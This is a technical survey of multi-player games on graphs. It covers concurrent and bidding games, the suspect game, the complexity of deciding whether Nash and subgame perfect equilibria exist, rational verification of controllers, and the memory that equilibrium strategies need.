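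In a finite turn-based reachability game, even one with chance moves, both players have optimal positional strategies. In a finite concurrent game, the player who wants to avoid the target always has an optimal memoryless strategy, but the player who wants to reach it may not have an optimal strategy. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, give a procedure that finds the vertices from which the reaching player has an optimal strategy. They also identify which kinds of interaction at a vertex guarantee that this player has one.

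In the hide-or-run game, the highest probability of winning that Bob can guarantee is 0, yet he has a strategy that wins with positive probability against every strategy of Ann's. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger call such strategies hyperoptimal in *Beyond Optimality* (2026). For his strategy, Bob secretly tosses a coin before the game. If it shows heads, he never throws, and if it shows tails, he throws with probability 1/2 in every round.

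Suppose Ann plans to run in round n. The snowball hits her only if the coin showed tails, Bob waited in the first n − 1 rounds, and he throws in round n. The probability of this is 1/2 · 2^(−n), which is 1/4 if she runs in the first round, 1/8 in the second and 1/2048 in the tenth. The longer she hides before running, the better her chances, but if she hides forever, she wins only with probability 1/2. She can make her probability of winning as close to 1 as she likes but never equal to 1, so she has no best reply.

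### Why visible turns and dice are not enough

*Randomness for Free* (2010) explains why simultaneous choices cannot, in general, be replaced by visible moves and chance moves. A turn-based game whose chance moves have rational probabilities always has a rational value, but a concurrent game can have an irrational value even without chance moves.

A variant of hide-or-run shows how. Whenever Ann hides and Bob waits, they now play matching pennies. If the coins match, they go on to the next round, and if the coins differ, Ann loses. Let v be the value of the game for Ann. Matching pennies then gives her v/2, since she reaches the next round half the time. Suppose that she runs with probability r:

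- If Bob throws, she wins with probability 1 − r.
- If Bob waits, she wins with probability r + (1 − r)v/2.

Ann's best r makes both of these equal to v. Substituting r = 1 − v gives v = 1 − v + v²/2, or v² − 4v + 2 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is v = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. Ann attains this value by running with probability √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 in every round. No turn-based game whose chance moves have rational probabilities has this value.

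*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* recalls that in larger games even a nearly optimal strategy may need probabilities as small as 1 divided by 2 to an exponentially large power. Writing out such numbers takes exponential space.

### When nobody knows who deviated

Concurrent moves also affect punishments. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose x or y at a vertex m, at the same time. If they choose the same, the token goes to u and stays there, and both lose. If they choose differently, it goes to w, which belongs to a third player, Cem. He then sends it to a final vertex where Ann wins and Bob loses, or to one where Bob wins and Ann loses. Cem wins in every case, so he is willing to punish either of them.

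Suppose that strategies depend only on the vertices the token has visited, and that Ann and Bob both plan to choose x, which leads to u. If either of them switched to y, the token would go to w, and Cem would see the same history, mw, whoever had switched. His plan must let either Ann or Bob win at w, and that player gains by switching, so no equilibrium has the outcome u.

Determinacy does not fail here, because Bob and Cem together can stop Ann by having Cem send the token to Bob's final vertex, and Ann and Cem can stop Bob in the same way. The play that ends at u avoids the winning regions of both its losers, so it would pass the test for turn-based games. But Cem needs a different punishment for each loser and doesn't know which to use.

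If Cem can see the actions as well as the vertices, the play becomes an equilibrium outcome. After (y, x) he knows that Ann switched, so he lets Bob win, and after (x, y) he lets Ann win. The play is also an equilibrium outcome if Ann and Bob choose one after the other and everyone sees their choices, since Cem can then tell from the history who left the agreed play first.

In a distributed system, a component often sees only the effects of what the others do, so Bouyer and colleagues let strategies depend only on the visited vertices. *Nash Equilibria in Games over Graphs Equipped with a Communication Mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) studies the cases in between, where each player sees the actions of some of the others and receives messages from them.

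In their example, players 2, 3 and 4 each get a payoff of 1 on the agreed play, and any one of them can divert the token to where they could all get 2. Players 0 and 1, who always get nothing, can then jointly send the token to one of three final vertices, each of which gives nothing to a different one of the three. They have to know who diverted the token to choose the vertex that punishes that player.

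In one arrangement, player 4 sees what player 3 does, player 0 sees what player 4 does, and player 1 hears from player 0. If player 3 or 4 deviates, both judges learn of it. If someone has deviated and the judges hear nothing, it must have been player 2, although nobody saw it. In another arrangement, the judges can learn only about player 4, so they cannot tell whether player 2 or player 3 deviated, and the agreed play is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

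Bouyer and Thomasset prove that a simple rule is enough for all such games. Anyone who sees a player deviate reports that player's name, and everyone who receives the name passes it on. More elaborate messages don't produce any further equilibrium outcomes.

### The suspect game

The suspect game of Bouyer and colleagues handles uncertainty about the deviator in general. It turns the question of whether a play π is an equilibrium outcome into a turn-based game between two new players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that π is stable, and Adam looks for a profitable deviation. A position consists of a vertex and a set of suspects, which at first contains everybody. Each round has three steps:

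1. Eve proposes one action for every player of the original game.
2. Adam chooses the next vertex. He may obey, which means choosing the vertex that her proposal leads to, or he may choose another.
3. A player remains a suspect only if they could have brought the token to that vertex by changing nothing but their own action. If Adam obeys, all the suspects remain.

The set of suspects can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. When the original payoffs are 0 and 1, Eve wins unless one of the remaining suspects loses π and wins the new play. In particular, she wins if no suspects remain, because no single player could have caused the new play.

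Bouyer and colleagues prove that π is the outcome of an equilibrium exactly when, in the suspect game, Eve can propose π move by move, with Adam obeying, and could still win if he disobeyed at any point. If the objectives are prefix-independent, this means that the play never leaves her winning region. The earlier test, in which a play must avoid the winning regions of the players who lose it, is the turn-based version.

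We can apply the test to the play π that goes to u in the example with Cem. Eve proposes (x, x) at m, and Adam moves the token to w instead. Either Ann or Bob could have caused this, but Cem had no choice to make at m, so the suspects are Ann and Bob. Eve now has to propose a move for Cem. If she proposes Ann's final vertex, Adam obeys and Ann, a suspect who loses π, wins. If she proposes Bob's, Adam obeys and Bob, who also loses π, wins. Eve loses either way, so π is not an equilibrium outcome.

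Now suppose Ann chooses first and everyone sees her choice before Bob chooses. If Adam departs from Eve's proposal at Ann's turn, only Ann is a suspect, and Eve has Cem let Bob win if the token reaches w. If Adam departs at Bob's turn, only Bob is a suspect, and Eve has Cem let Ann win. Eve wins in both cases.

In a longer game, a set of two suspects may shrink to one when the token moves in a way that only one of them could have caused. The other players can then start punishing that suspect, if it isn't too late.

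The suspect game is only polynomially larger than the original game, even though n players have 2ⁿ possible sets of suspects. If k players are suspects after a deviation, each had at least two actions at that vertex, so the original game's table already had at least 2^k entries there. In a turn-based game, only one suspect is left after the first deviation.

The construction needs strategies without randomisation. If Ann has agreed to show heads half the time and shows tails, nobody can tell from that single move whether she has kept to the agreement.

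### Iterated Boolean games

Iterated Boolean games, in which the players set their variables anew in every round, are concurrent games written in logical notation. Each vertex is an assignment of true or false to all the variables. A player's actions are the possible settings of their own variables, and the players' choices together form the next vertex. Twenty variables give more than a million vertices, but the game can be described by listing only the variables, their owners and the goals.

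A goal is a formula of linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and F for "at some point". A player wins if the infinite sequence of assignments makes their formula true. In an example adapted from Gutierrez and colleagues, Ann and Bob each go to either the ballet or a prize fight every weekend, and they cannot coordinate. Ann sets the variable p and Bob sets q, where true means going to the ballet.

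- Ann's goal is G(p ↔ q): they always go to the same place.
- Bob's goal is F(p ∧ q) ∧ F(p ∧ ¬q): at least once he is at the ballet with Ann, and at least once he is at the fight while she is at the ballet.

In one equilibrium, they go to the ballet together on the first weekend and to the fight together every weekend after that. Ann wins and Bob loses, and he can't change this alone because he needs Ann to be at the ballet on two weekends and she goes only once. If they planned to go to the ballet together twice, he could win by going to the fight instead the second time.

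In every equilibrium Ann and Bob always go to the same place, because Ann can predict where any fixed strategy of Bob's will take him and go there too. So the equilibrium outcomes are the plays in which they always go to the same place and go to the ballet at most once. The paper's description also includes the play in which they go to the ballet every weekend, but this is a mistake, since Bob could win by going to the fight on the second weekend.

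Cem's difficulty cannot arise in these games. The new assignment shows the value of every variable, and each variable has one owner, so everybody can see who departed from the plan. An equilibrium without randomisation still need not exist, because the goals may depend on the first round alone, and that round can be a game of matching pennies. *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (2020) notes that most research on Boolean games leaves randomisation out.

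### Bidding for the next move

Bidding games lie between turn-based and concurrent games, because the players bid simultaneously but only the winner of the auction moves the token. Avni and Sadhukhan (2025), in *Mean-payoff and Energy Discrete-Bidding Games*, describe them as concurrent games in a compact notation. Each vertex of the full concurrent game pairs a vertex of the graph with a division of the money among the players. If two players share a million cents on a four-vertex graph, the full game has more than four million vertices.

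When bids are whole numbers of coins, a fixed order for settling ties makes these games determined. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games* gives an example that has no such order and is not determined. Players 1 and 2 play against players 3 and 4, each player has one coin, and the side that wins the first auction wins the game. Suppose that player 3 wins ties against player 1, player 1 against player 4, player 4 against player 2, and player 2 against player 3. Whichever player a side has bid, the other side has a player who wins the tie. In the full example, this remains true if both players on a side bid. The side that reveals its bids first therefore loses, as in matching pennies, so neither side has a winning strategy.

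A fixed order rules out such cycles. One of the four players then wins every tie, and that player's side can announce a bid of one coin in advance and still win. The general proof shows that in every position one side has a bid it could announce in advance and still win, so keeping the bids secret does not affect who wins.

Bids can also be any fraction of a total budget of 1, with the higher bidder paying the other. In *Generalized Bidding Games*, Asadi, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) allow a graph to have both auctioned vertices and vertices with owners. They prove that, for parity objectives, every vertex has a threshold budget above which Ann wins and below which she loses.

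If every auctioned vertex has two outgoing edges, we can find the threshold by replacing each auction with a fair coin toss. The threshold is 1 minus Ann's highest possible probability of winning the resulting game. The table applies this to the passing game, where Ann tries to reach t and Bob tries only to stop her.

| Vertex a | Vertex b | Budget with which Ann wins from a |
|---|---|---|
| Ann owns it | Bob owns it | none is enough |
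| auction | auction | more than 2/3 |
| Ann owns it | auction | any budget above 0 |

In the second row, the coin sends the token from a to s or b and from b to a or t, each with probability 1/2. From a, the token reaches t with probability 1/3, so the threshold is 2/3.

In the last row, Ann always passes and bids everything she has at b. To keep the token away from t, Bob has to bid at least as much and pay her that bid, so her budget at least doubles each time the token comes back. If she starts with a thousandth of the money, she has more than half of it after nine such rounds, and Bob can no longer match her bid.

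## Computing equilibria: who can win together, at what cost, with how much memory

Every turn-based Boolean game with omega-regular objectives has a Nash equilibrium and a subgame perfect equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. Constructing an arbitrary equilibrium may not help much either, because every player may lose in it. The designer of a system wants to know whether there is an equilibrium in which the system wins, and perhaps which other players can win with it.

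### The constrained existence problem

The input of the constrained existence problem is a game with a starting vertex and two lists of 0s and 1s, x and y, with one entry per player. The question is whether some equilibrium has payoffs p with xᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every player i. Player i must win if xᵢ = yᵢ = 1, must lose if xᵢ = yᵢ = 0, and is free to do either if xᵢ = 0 and yᵢ = 1. In the passing game starting at a, the answer is "yes" if Ann must win and Bob is free, and "no" if both must win.

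The constrained problem for Nash equilibria is at least as hard as solving a two-sided game, in which one player, Ann, plays against all the others. Suppose Ann has a prefix-independent objective and the other players lose every play, so they never gain by deviating. Then an equilibrium in which Ann loses exists exactly when she cannot force a win.

### A certificate for Nash equilibria

Ummels proves that the problem is in NP for Nash equilibria when all players have Streett objectives, which include Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives. The certificate for a "yes" answer has these parts:

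- the set of winners, which must respect x and y
- a path from the starting vertex to a set U of vertices, within which the token can get from any vertex to any other
- for each loser, a positional joint strategy with which the others defeat that player from every vertex of the path and of U

The agreed play follows the path and then keeps visiting every vertex of U forever, so the vertices it visits infinitely often are exactly those in U. An algorithm can check directly that U satisfies the winners' objectives and none of the losers'. To check a punishment, it deletes the edges that the joint strategy doesn't use. Only the loser then has choices left, and a polynomial-time search shows whether some path still lets the loser win. If no path does, the play avoids the winning regions of its losers, so it passes the outcome test.

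Positional punishments are enough because the opponents of a player with a Streett objective have a Rabin objective and so never need memory.

The problem is in NP, even though deciding whether a player with a Streett objective can force a win is coNP-complete. The certificate describes a play that the winners win, so it only has to show that the losers can't force a win. Deciding that a player can't force a win is in NP, because it is the complement of a coNP problem.

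### From satisfiability to a game

Ummels shows that the problem is NP-hard for co-Büchi objectives by turning a logical formula C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ into a game. Each clause Cⱼ is a disjunction of literals, which are variables or negated variables. The players are Ann and one player for each variable.

- Each clause has a vertex that belongs to Ann. From there she moves the token to one of the clause's literals.
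- Each literal in each clause has its own vertex, which belongs to the variable's player. An edge leads from it to the next clause, or from the last clause back to C₁.
- Each vertex for a negated literal has a second edge, to a sink where the token stays forever.

Ann wins if the token never reaches the sink. The player of a variable X wins if the token visits the vertices for the positive literal X only finitely often. Ummels states that the formula is satisfiable exactly when there is an equilibrium in which Ann wins.

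Suppose some assignment makes the formula true. Ann always moves to a true literal, and the literals' owners always pass the token to the next clause, so the token never reaches the sink and Ann wins. If X is false, its player wins too, because the token never visits a positive X. If X is true, its player loses, but the token visits only the positive ones among that player's vertices. These have a single outgoing edge, so the player never has a choice and cannot gain by deviating.

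Now suppose there is an equilibrium in which Ann wins. The token goes round all the clauses forever. Set each variable X to true if the token visits positive vertices of X infinitely often, and to false otherwise. The player of a true variable loses. The token therefore never visits that variable's negated vertices, because the player would move from there to the sink and win. In every clause Ann chooses some literal infinitely often. If it is a positive X, then X is true. If it is ¬X, then X is false, because the token never visits the negated vertices of a true variable. Every clause therefore contains a true literal.

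For example, take the formula (X ∨ Y) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬Y), with Bob as the player of X and Carol as the player of Y. If Ann always chooses X in the first clause and ¬Y in the second, Bob loses without ever having a choice, and Carol wins. If Ann chose X and then ¬X, Bob would go to the sink and Ann would lose.

The same game proves hardness for subgame perfect equilibria if we add that the player of a true variable would move to the sink from a negated vertex if Ann sent the token there. Brihaye and colleagues point out that it also works for weak subgame perfect equilibria, because moving to the sink changes only one move.

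### Complexity by objective

The table gives the complexity of the constrained existence problem when all players have the same type of objective and the target sets or colours are marked on the graph.

| Objective | Nash | Subgame perfect | Weak subgame perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
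| Büchi | polynomial | in NP | in NP |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Ummels proved the Büchi, co-Büchi and parity results for Nash equilibria. Brihaye and colleagues proved the results for weak equilibria and the PSPACE-completeness results for subgame perfect ones. For parity objectives, the subgame perfect problem was previously known only to be NP-hard and solvable in exponential time. Brice closed this gap with the negotiation function, whose labellings are short because they assign just a 0 or 1 to each vertex.

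Büchi objectives are easy for Nash equilibria because touring a larger set of vertices can only help the players. A player wins as soon as the tour includes one vertex of their target set. Ummels's algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Compute every player's winning region, and delete the target vertices of the players who must lose.
2. Split the remaining graph into strongly connected components, the largest sets within which the token can get from any vertex to any other.
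3. For each component, find the players who would lose if the token toured all of it. If one of them must win, discard the component.
4. If the component avoids the winning regions of all these losers, it can serve as U, provided that a path leads to it that avoids those regions too. Otherwise delete the vertices in those regions and go back to step 2 with what is left.

The deletions in step 4 are safe because a player who loses when the token keeps visiting the whole component also loses when it keeps visiting only part of it. Any possible U must therefore avoid that player's winning region. With co-Büchi objectives, a player who loses on the whole component can win on part of it, so the algorithm could delete vertices that belong to a possible U.

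For the other objectives, the constrained problem can be easier for weak subgame perfect equilibria than for Nash equilibria. With Muller objectives that list sets of colours, it is NP-complete for weak subgame perfect equilibria but PSPACE-hard for Nash equilibria, where it includes solving two-sided Muller games. The weak version is easier because a weak equilibrium has a certificate that doesn't require solving a two-sided game.

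Brihaye and colleagues call this certificate a good symbolic witness. It contains one lasso for the starting vertex and one for every possible move, which shows how the game would continue after that move. The short lassos described earlier are enough, and with n players there are at most |V|·n + 1 of them. The witness is good if no player can gain by leaving one of its lassos with a different move and then following the lasso for that move.

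In the signing game, suppose the lasso from the start is v₁ followed by "no" forever, and the lasso for Ann's signing is v₂ followed by "no" forever. This witness is not good, because on the second lasso Bob could move to "yes" and win. If both lassos end at "yes", nobody has a better move and the witness is good. Checking this only requires comparing the payoffs of lassos, which are easy to compute even for a Muller objective.

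### Why reachability is harder than parity

For subgame perfect equilibria, the problem is PSPACE-complete with reachability goals but only NP-complete with parity goals, although reachability looks simpler. Reachability is harder because it requires keeping track of which players have already won, since those players no longer care what happens.

Brihaye and colleagues use this in their hardness proof. They start from a quantified formula such as ∃x ∀y φ, which is true if some value of x makes φ true for both values of y. Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the game, Ann sets the variables that follow ∃ and Bob sets those that follow ∀. They take turns choosing whether the token visits the vertex for a variable or the one for its negation.

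The token then moves through one vertex per clause, each owned by a different clause player, who can stop the game at a final vertex of their own or pass the token on. If all of them pass, the game ends at a vertex where Ann wins, and if any of them stops, Bob wins. A clause player wins by reaching either one of the clause's literals or their own final vertex. A player whose clause is already true can therefore pass and still win, but a player whose clause is false can win only by stopping.

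The formula ∃x ∀y (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) requires x and y to have the same value. It is false because Bob can always choose the other value. If Ann makes x true, Bob makes y false. The second clause is then false, so in a subgame perfect equilibrium its player stops and Bob wins. If Ann makes x false, Bob makes y true and the first clause's player stops. So Ann loses in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

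Ann can still win in a Nash equilibrium where she makes x true, Bob makes y true, and both clause players always pass. If Bob switched to y false, the second clause's player would still pass, giving up a win to punish him. For Nash equilibria, Ann therefore needs only one assignment that makes all the clauses true, which is ordinary satisfiability. Subgame perfection requires the clause players to respond in their own interest to every choice Bob could make, which adds the "for all".

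For the upper bound, the obvious method adds the record of past winners to each vertex, creating up to 2ⁿ copies of the graph. Brihaye and colleagues avoid writing this graph out by turning the problem into a debate. One side proposes a lasso, the other picks a player and a deviation from it, and the first side answers with a lasso on which that player does no better. The record of winners can only grow, so each lasso needs at most (n + 1)·|V| moves, and the second side runs out of new deviations after n²·|V|. With ten players and 100 vertices, lassos have at most 1,100 moves and debates at most 10,000 deviations, while the larger graph could have 102,400 vertices. Exploring all such debates one after another takes only polynomial memory.

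Reachability is already hard for Nash equilibria, for a simpler reason. Suppose Ann owns every vertex with a choice and has already won. She sets the variables of a formula one after another, as in the game above, and the token then stays at a final vertex. Each clause has its own player, whose targets are the clause's literals. Every play is an equilibrium outcome, but a play on which everybody wins exists only if the formula is satisfiable. This would fail if the token returned to the start, because Ann could visit x in one round and ¬x in the next. With Büchi goals, she can satisfy players with conflicting targets by alternating like this forever whenever the token can return.

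### What fixing the number of players changes

The hardness proofs need many players, one for each variable or clause. In practice a system may have a large graph but only a few components, so the complexity for a small number of players matters.

For Nash equilibria with parity objectives, Ummels shows that the difficulty depends on the number d of free players, those whose result the question leaves open. An algorithm can try all 2^d combinations of winners and, for each one, look for a suitable play that avoids the losers' winning regions. If the question fixes every player's result, there is only one combination to try. For fixed d, the problem is therefore no harder than computing the winning regions of parity games. In 2008 nobody knew how to do that in polynomial time, and Ummels could show only that the fixed-d problem is in both NP and coNP. The translation into mean-payoff games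 and the 2026 algorithm of Lu, Xiao and Fang, both described earlier, put parity games in P, so Ummels's argument now gives a polynomial algorithm for any fixed d.

With reachability goals, however, the problem is NP-hard even when every player must win and no player's outcome is left open, as in the game where Ann sets the variables one by one. It becomes polynomial only if the total number of players is fixed, because the record of who has already won then has a fixed number of possible values.

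Brihaye and colleagues prove that the weak subgame perfect problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of players and all the omega-regular objectives they consider. Their algorithm labels each vertex with the payoffs of all plays from there, then removes the impossible payoffs. In the signing game, v₁ and v₂ each start with the labels (0, 0) and (1, 1), while "yes" has only (1, 1) and "no" has only (0, 0).

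1. Bob can move from v₂ to "yes", where his payoff is certain to be 1. So (0, 0) disappears from v₂.
2. Ann can move from v₁ to v₂, where her payoff is now certain to be 1. So (0, 0) disappears from v₁.

After each removal, the algorithm also checks whether the other vertices labelled with the removed payoff can still achieve it using only vertices that have that label. When no more labels change, those at the starting vertex are exactly the payoffs of weak equilibria. With n players, each vertex has at most 2ⁿ labels, so for reachability, safety, Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives the running time is exponential only in the number of players.

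The Nash equilibrium problem can be hard even when the number of players is fixed. Ummels shows, by a reduction from SAT, that it is NP-hard for two players with Streett objectives. One player chooses literals and wins every play. The other chooses the next clause and wins if, for each variable, the token visits both or neither of its literals infinitely often. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the second player can lose in an equilibrium.

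### Other equilibria, simultaneous moves and chance

In a secure equilibrium, players who cannot improve their own result try to make others lose. Mizuno, Takata and Seki (2025), in *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, study the problem of deciding whether a secure equilibrium exists in which a given set of players wins and all the others lose. They show that this problem is in coNP for Büchi objectives, in NP for co-Büchi objectives and in PSPACE for parity objectives. For parity objectives it is also NP-hard and coNP-hard.

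For Nash equilibria and parity objectives, the same question is no harder than computing the winning regions of parity games, because it fixes whether each player wins or loses. Secure equilibria are harder because of the threats that deter deviations. In a Nash equilibrium, the other players only have to stop a loser from winning. In a secure equilibrium, they also have to stop a winner from deviating in a way that keeps the win, makes another winner lose and lets no loser win. Whether they succeed depends on every player's objective, so the two-sided game between the deviator and the others is no longer a parity game.

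Strong secure equilibria must also withstand deviations by groups of players. Brice and co-authors proved that the problem for these equilibria is PSPACE-complete when the colours are on the graph and EXPTIME-complete when each player's goal is a separate parity automaton.

Separate automata also raise the complexity for the more familiar equilibria. Bruyère and colleagues study games in which each player has finitely many payoffs and an automaton recognises the plays with each payoff. The constrained problem is EXPTIME-complete for both Nash and subgame perfect equilibria. For subgame perfect equilibria, this holds even with two players, and also with three payoffs per player. For Nash equilibria, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the number of payoffs is fixed. The Nash problem is therefore in PSPACE for Boolean games with goals of this kind, since each player has two payoffs.

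In the hardness proof, two players simulate a computation together. In each round, one player writes down the machine's current state and memory, one of them picks the next step, and each may then flag a mistake by the other. A player who makes a false accusation gets the same penalty as one who misses a mistake, so in equilibrium both players report the computation correctly.

In concurrent games, plain existence is no longer trivial, and Bouyer and colleagues find that it is as hard as constrained existence for each of these objectives:

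- Reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives are NP-complete, as in turn-based games.
- Büchi objectives are P-complete.
- Parity objectives are complete for the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may put a batch of questions to an NP solver, all at the same time.

The complexity changes for parity goals because of the suspect game. If it is unclear which player deviated, the others have to make all the suspects lose. This combines several parity objectives into a Streett objective, and deciding whether a side can force one is coNP-complete. These results assume that the input lists every entry of the transition table.

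Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a game with chance moves and reachability or Büchi objectives has an equilibrium with the required payoffs. They proved a similar result for games without chance moves in which the players may randomise. This is consistent with the table because, in turn-based games without chance moves, randomising doesn't affect whether chosen players can win with certainty and others lose with certainty.

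Brice and co-authors recover decidability by changing how players value uncertain outcomes. An extreme pessimist judges a gamble by its worst possible result, and an extreme optimist by its best. If every player is one or the other, the problem is NP-complete, and if all are optimists it is P-complete. Brice justifies pessimism with the example of a system that must be completely safe, such as a dam. An optimist might be a hacker who can retry without limit.

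### Checking every rational response

A "yes" to the constrained existence problem means that some equilibrium meets the constraints, but the players may settle on a different one. For example, in the game built from a quantified formula, Ann wins in some subgame perfect equilibrium if the formula is true. But a clause player who has already won is indifferent between passing and stopping. If such a player plans to stop, the result can still be a subgame perfect equilibrium in which Ann loses.

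Rational verification addresses this objection by checking one player's strategy against every rational response. Suppose Ann is the system and her strategy is a controller with m memory states. The controller passes if Ann wins in every equilibrium that the other players could reach while she follows the controller. These equilibria may be Nash or subgame perfect. Every subgame perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so a controller that passes for Nash responses also passes for subgame perfect ones.

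Brice shows that this problem is closely linked to constrained existence. We can see the link by building Ann's strategy into the graph:

1. Pair each vertex with a memory state, which gives at most m·|V| vertices.
2. At Ann's vertices, keep only the edge that her strategy chooses. She now has no decisions left.
3. Ask whether the new game has an equilibrium in which Ann loses and everyone else is free.

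The controller is correct exactly when the answer is "no". If Ann always passes in the passing game, the only play from a on which she loses is endless passing. As we saw, this is not an equilibrium outcome if Bob wins at s or t, so her strategy is correct. If he wins only at s, endless passing is an equilibrium outcome, and her strategy fails.

The complexity of rational verification therefore follows from the table by swapping "yes" and "no". Polynomial and PSPACE-complete problems keep their complexity, while NP-complete ones become coNP-complete. For co-Büchi objectives, for example, we can take the game from the satisfiability reduction and add a player who owns no vertices and wins exactly when the token reaches the sink. This player wins in every equilibrium exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

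So for parity objectives, checking all equilibria is no harder, in this sense, than finding one good one. Designing a controller is a larger task than checking one, because the designer must also search for a strategy that passes the check. That search is the adversarial problem from earlier, and both it and the check require knowing the other players' goals.

Brice also points out that if the others have no equilibrium once Ann's strategy is fixed, then every equilibrium is trivially good for her. A controller could therefore pass by leaving the others without a stable response. This can happen with mean payoffs and subgame perfect equilibria, but not in turn-based Boolean games with omega-regular objectives, where the remaining players always have an equilibrium. For the cases where it can happen, Brice proposes checking the responses that come as close to equilibrium as possible.

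### How much memory an equilibrium needs

The certificate for a Nash equilibrium also limits the memory the players need. Ummels describes a finite automaton that plays for every player. While the players keep to the agreed play, it tracks their position on the tour and the next expected vertex. After a deviation, it only needs to store which player to punish, because the punishing strategies are positional. For n players with parity objectives, the number of states is at most proportional to n·|V|, so ten players on a graph with 100 vertices need on the order of a thousand states.

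A weak subgame perfect equilibrium must specify how play continues after every deviation. Brihaye and colleagues bound the memory this takes by a constant times n·|V|³ for prefix-independent objectives. For reachability and safety objectives, the continuation may depend on who has already won or lost, so the bound has an extra factor of 2^(3n), about a billion for ten players.

Players sometimes need memory even if they may randomise. Suppose the token starts at c, which Carol owns. She can move it to x, from which it returns to c, or to y, where it stays forever. Ann wants to reach x, Bob wants to reach y, and Carol always wins. Both Ann and Bob win if Carol moves to x once and then to y. A strategy without memory moves to x with the same probability p at every visit to c. If p is 1, the token never reaches y and Bob loses. If p is less than 1, the token goes straight to y with probability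 1 − p, and Ann loses. For both to win with certainty, Carol has to remember whether the token has been to x.

An equilibrium may need much less memory if we don't insist on particular winners. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* studies equilibria in which no player uses memory.

### Six players in a circle

The six-player game from the comparison with normal form shows that positional strategies are not enough. With the players numbered clockwise, players 1, 3 and 5, the leavers, want the token to get more than one step away from them at some point, and players 2, 4 and 6, the stayers, want it always to stay within one step of them.

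We have already seen that a positional profile cannot be an equilibrium from every vertex if all three leavers pass in the same direction. If they don't, two of them pass to the same stayer. By symmetry, we can assume that players 1 and 3 both pass to 2, and that 5 passes to 6. Player 6 must then pass back to 5, because passing to 1 would send the token on to 2, two steps away from 6. The rest depends on player 4, who loses from their own vertex with either choice.

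- If 4 passes to 3, the token goes back and forth between 5 and 6 once it gets there, and player 5 loses. Player 5 could pass to 4 instead, who sends it on to 3, two steps from 5.
- If 4 passes to 5, then player 2 decides which leaver loses. If 2 passes to 1, player 1 could win by passing to 6, who sends the token on to 5. If 2 passes to 3, player 3 could win by passing to 4, who also sends it on to 5.

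No positional profile is an equilibrium from all six vertices, because some player can always gain by deviating from at least one of them. The paper adds a seventh vertex, from which its owner can send the token to any of the six. A subgame perfect equilibrium from the seventh vertex must also be an equilibrium from each of the six, so it cannot be positional.

Having each player pass the token left or right with probability 1/2 solves the problem. The token then eventually visits every vertex with probability 1, so the leavers win. A stayer who always passed to the same side would still lose, because the neighbour on that side would eventually send the token onwards. No player can gain by changing strategy, wherever the token starts.

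A memoryless randomised subgame perfect equilibrium always exists if each player has a reachability objective, a safety objective or a simple kind of Muller objective. A Muller objective is of this kind if, for every winning set of vertices, either all its subsets or all its supersets are also winning. Examples are Büchi objectives, co-Büchi objectives and parity objectives with three colours of which only the middle one is odd. Different players may have different types of objective, and in the equilibrium each player wins with probability 0 or 1 from every vertex.

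The proof gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works backwards from the places where the token can get stuck:

1. Find a strongly connected component that the token cannot leave. If a player would lose there when everyone moves at random, but could win by keeping the token inside part of it, fix that player's positional strategy for doing so and start again.
2. Otherwise let everybody in the component move at random, and note who wins.
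3. At vertices outside the component, choose an edge to a place where the vertex's owner wins, if there is one.
4. Delete edges to places where the owner loses, as long as another edge remains. If only one edge remains and its end is settled, choose it.
5. When nothing more follows, the deletions may have created a new component that the token cannot leave. Return to step 1.

In the signing game, the algorithm makes Bob and then Ann sign. In the passing game, Bob wins at s and Ann wins at t, so the algorithm deletes Ann's edge to s and Bob's edge to t, because each leads to a vertex where its owner loses. The token then goes back and forth between a and b forever, and both players lose. This is a correct answer, but a fast algorithm for finding some equilibrium doesn't solve the constrained problem.

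The passing game needs no coin tosses, because the token cannot leave a target vertex once it gets there. The paper proves that a positional subgame perfect equilibrium always exists when the token cannot leave any target or forbidden vertex. It is still open whether positional equilibria always exist when all players have reachability objectives, or when all have safety objectives.

For more complicated Muller objectives, the theorem fails even for Nash equilibria. In the paper's counterexample, two players move in turn forever. Ann chooses between vertices a and b, Bob chooses between c and d, and then it is Ann's turn again. The winner depends on which of the four vertices recur:

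- Ann wins if they are a and c, or b and d.
- Bob wins if they are a and d, or b and c.
- If exactly three recur, the player who keeps choosing the same vertex wins.
- If all four recur, both players lose.

The game has no memoryless equilibrium, even if the players can randomise. If neither randomises, the game is matching pennies, and the loser can win by switching. If only one randomises, that player loses but could win by always making the right choice. If both randomise, both lose, and either could win by always choosing the same vertex.

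Equilibria always exist when players have memory, so this game has one, and here the players need to remember only the last move. Bob answers a with d and b with c, so Ann can never win. Ann answers c with a and d with b, so Bob can never win. The token then cycles through a, d, b and c forever. Both players lose, but neither can win by changing only their own strategy.

The paper also cites a known result that turn-based reachability games with chance moves may have no memoryless Nash equilibrium, even when the token cannot leave any target.
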